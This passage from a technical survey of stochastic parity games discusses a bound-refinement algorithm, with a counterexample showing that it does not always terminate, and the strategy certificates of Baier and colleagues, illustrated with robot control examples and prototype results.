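3. If the controller wins by staying in such a set, the adversary has to leave. The algorithm raises the lower bounds in the set to the value of the adversary's best way out, or to 1 if there is none. If the adversary wins by staying, it reduces the upper bounds to the value of the controller's best way out, or to 0.

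In the example, the smaller game soon contains only "stay", which fails. The controller's way out is worth 0.5, so the upper bound falls to 0.5 in the second round.

The algorithm stops when the bounds at the starting state differ by at most 2η and returns their midpoint. The bounds are always valid, so the midpoint is within η of the true value.

The algorithm does not always stop, although Phalakarn and Hasuo also state that it does. Suppose the adversary owns s and the controller owns t, both of colour 1. In s the adversary can stay, move to t, or go through two corridor states to a lottery with a 0.9 chance of success. In t the controller can return to s or go to a state x. From x, each step leads to success with probability 1/4, to failure with probability 1/4, and otherwise back to x. The controller should always return to s, because play that stays in s and t for ever succeeds. The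 adversary's best reply is the lottery, so the value of s is 0.9. The bounds at s change as follows:

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.438 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.9 |
| limit | 0.5 | 0.9 |

From the fourth round on, the lower bound of t is always slightly above that of s when the algorithm selects actions, because the lower bound of x keeps rising towards 0.5. In the smaller game, the adversary can therefore stay in s but not move to t. The algorithm raises the bound of s to that of t, but by the next round the bound of t has risen again. It never treats s and t as one set, which the adversary can leave only through the lottery. For any tolerance below 0.2, the algorithm never terminates.

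The proof assumes that the limits of the bounds select the same actions as bounds close to those limits. This assumption fails here because the limits for s and t are equal. Treating bounds that differ by less than 0.01 as equal would solve this game in eight rounds, but that does not prove that a similar margin works in every game.

Phalakarn and Hasuo work through a six-state example, which takes three rounds, but report no implementation or benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the method is faster than strategy iteration in practice. Each round requires solving a game in which a player must be certain to win, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for that either.

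### Strategy certificates

A certificate lets someone check a guarantee without repeating the calculation that produced it. The certificates of Baier and colleagues also leave the controller some freedom. They begin with a region I that the controller should stay in, and a number x(s) between 0 and 1 for each state that bounds the probability of ever leaving I. To prove that play stays in I with probability at least λ, the numbers must meet four conditions:

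- x is at most 1 − λ in the starting state,
- x is 1 outside I,
- in the adversary's states in I, no action increases the expected value of x at the next step, and
- in the controller's states in I, its mixture of actions does not increase that expected value either.

The expected value of x then never rises during play. The value of x starts at no more than 1 − λ and equals 1 once play has left I, so play leaves I with probability at most 1 − λ. This bound holds for every adversary, and the controller may use unlimited memory.

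In one of their examples, a robot starts at one of two locations with equal probability and has to reach a factory. At each location it can take a safe path or a risky one, on which it gets stuck with probability 0.5. To guarantee a success probability of 0.75, we can set x to 0.25 at both locations, 1 where the robot is stuck and 0 at the factory. The condition at each location is then 0.25 ≥ 0.5r, where r is the probability of taking the risky path, so the robot may choose any r up to 0.5. A robot that always takes the risky path from one location and never from the other also succeeds with probability 0.75, but this strategy needs a different certificate, with x equal to 0.5 at the first location and 0 at the second. Every memoryless strategy that guarantees λ has a certificate.

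Besides staying in the region, the robot must keep maintaining machines at the factory and may enter a radiation area only finitely often. Baier and colleagues therefore add a template that lists actions the controller must never take, actions it may take only finitely often, and groups of actions from which it must keep choosing. With probability 1, a strategy that follows the template either satisfies the parity condition or leaves I. Together with x, this proves a satisfaction probability of at least λ.

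The template also allows randomised strategies. If the controller may take an action only finitely often, the probabilities of choosing it must have a finite sum. For example, the robot could enter the radiation area with probability 1/k² at its kth opportunity, but not with probability 1/k.

A certificate for λ does not show that λ is the best possible guarantee. If x(s) is 1 minus the worst-case value of s for every state s, and I contains all states with a positive value, then every strategy that follows the certificate is optimal from every state. At least one such strategy exists, though the template may exclude other optimal strategies. Constructing this certificate requires the exact values. In their tests with parity conditions, Baier and colleagues started from learned strategies, which are not optimal in general, so those certificates prove only what the learned strategies achieve.

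Their prototype took between 1 and about 67 seconds, excluding learning time, on parity games with 257 to 30,003 states. They also tried the certificates on a robot that shares a hallway with a person. The learned strategy guaranteed a probability of about 0.86. By choosing the action with the least mechanical wear whenever the certificate allowed it, the robot reduced its total wear by 40% without lowering that guarantee. The person in these simulations moved at random, so the guarantee against an adversary depends on the proof and the accuracy of the model.
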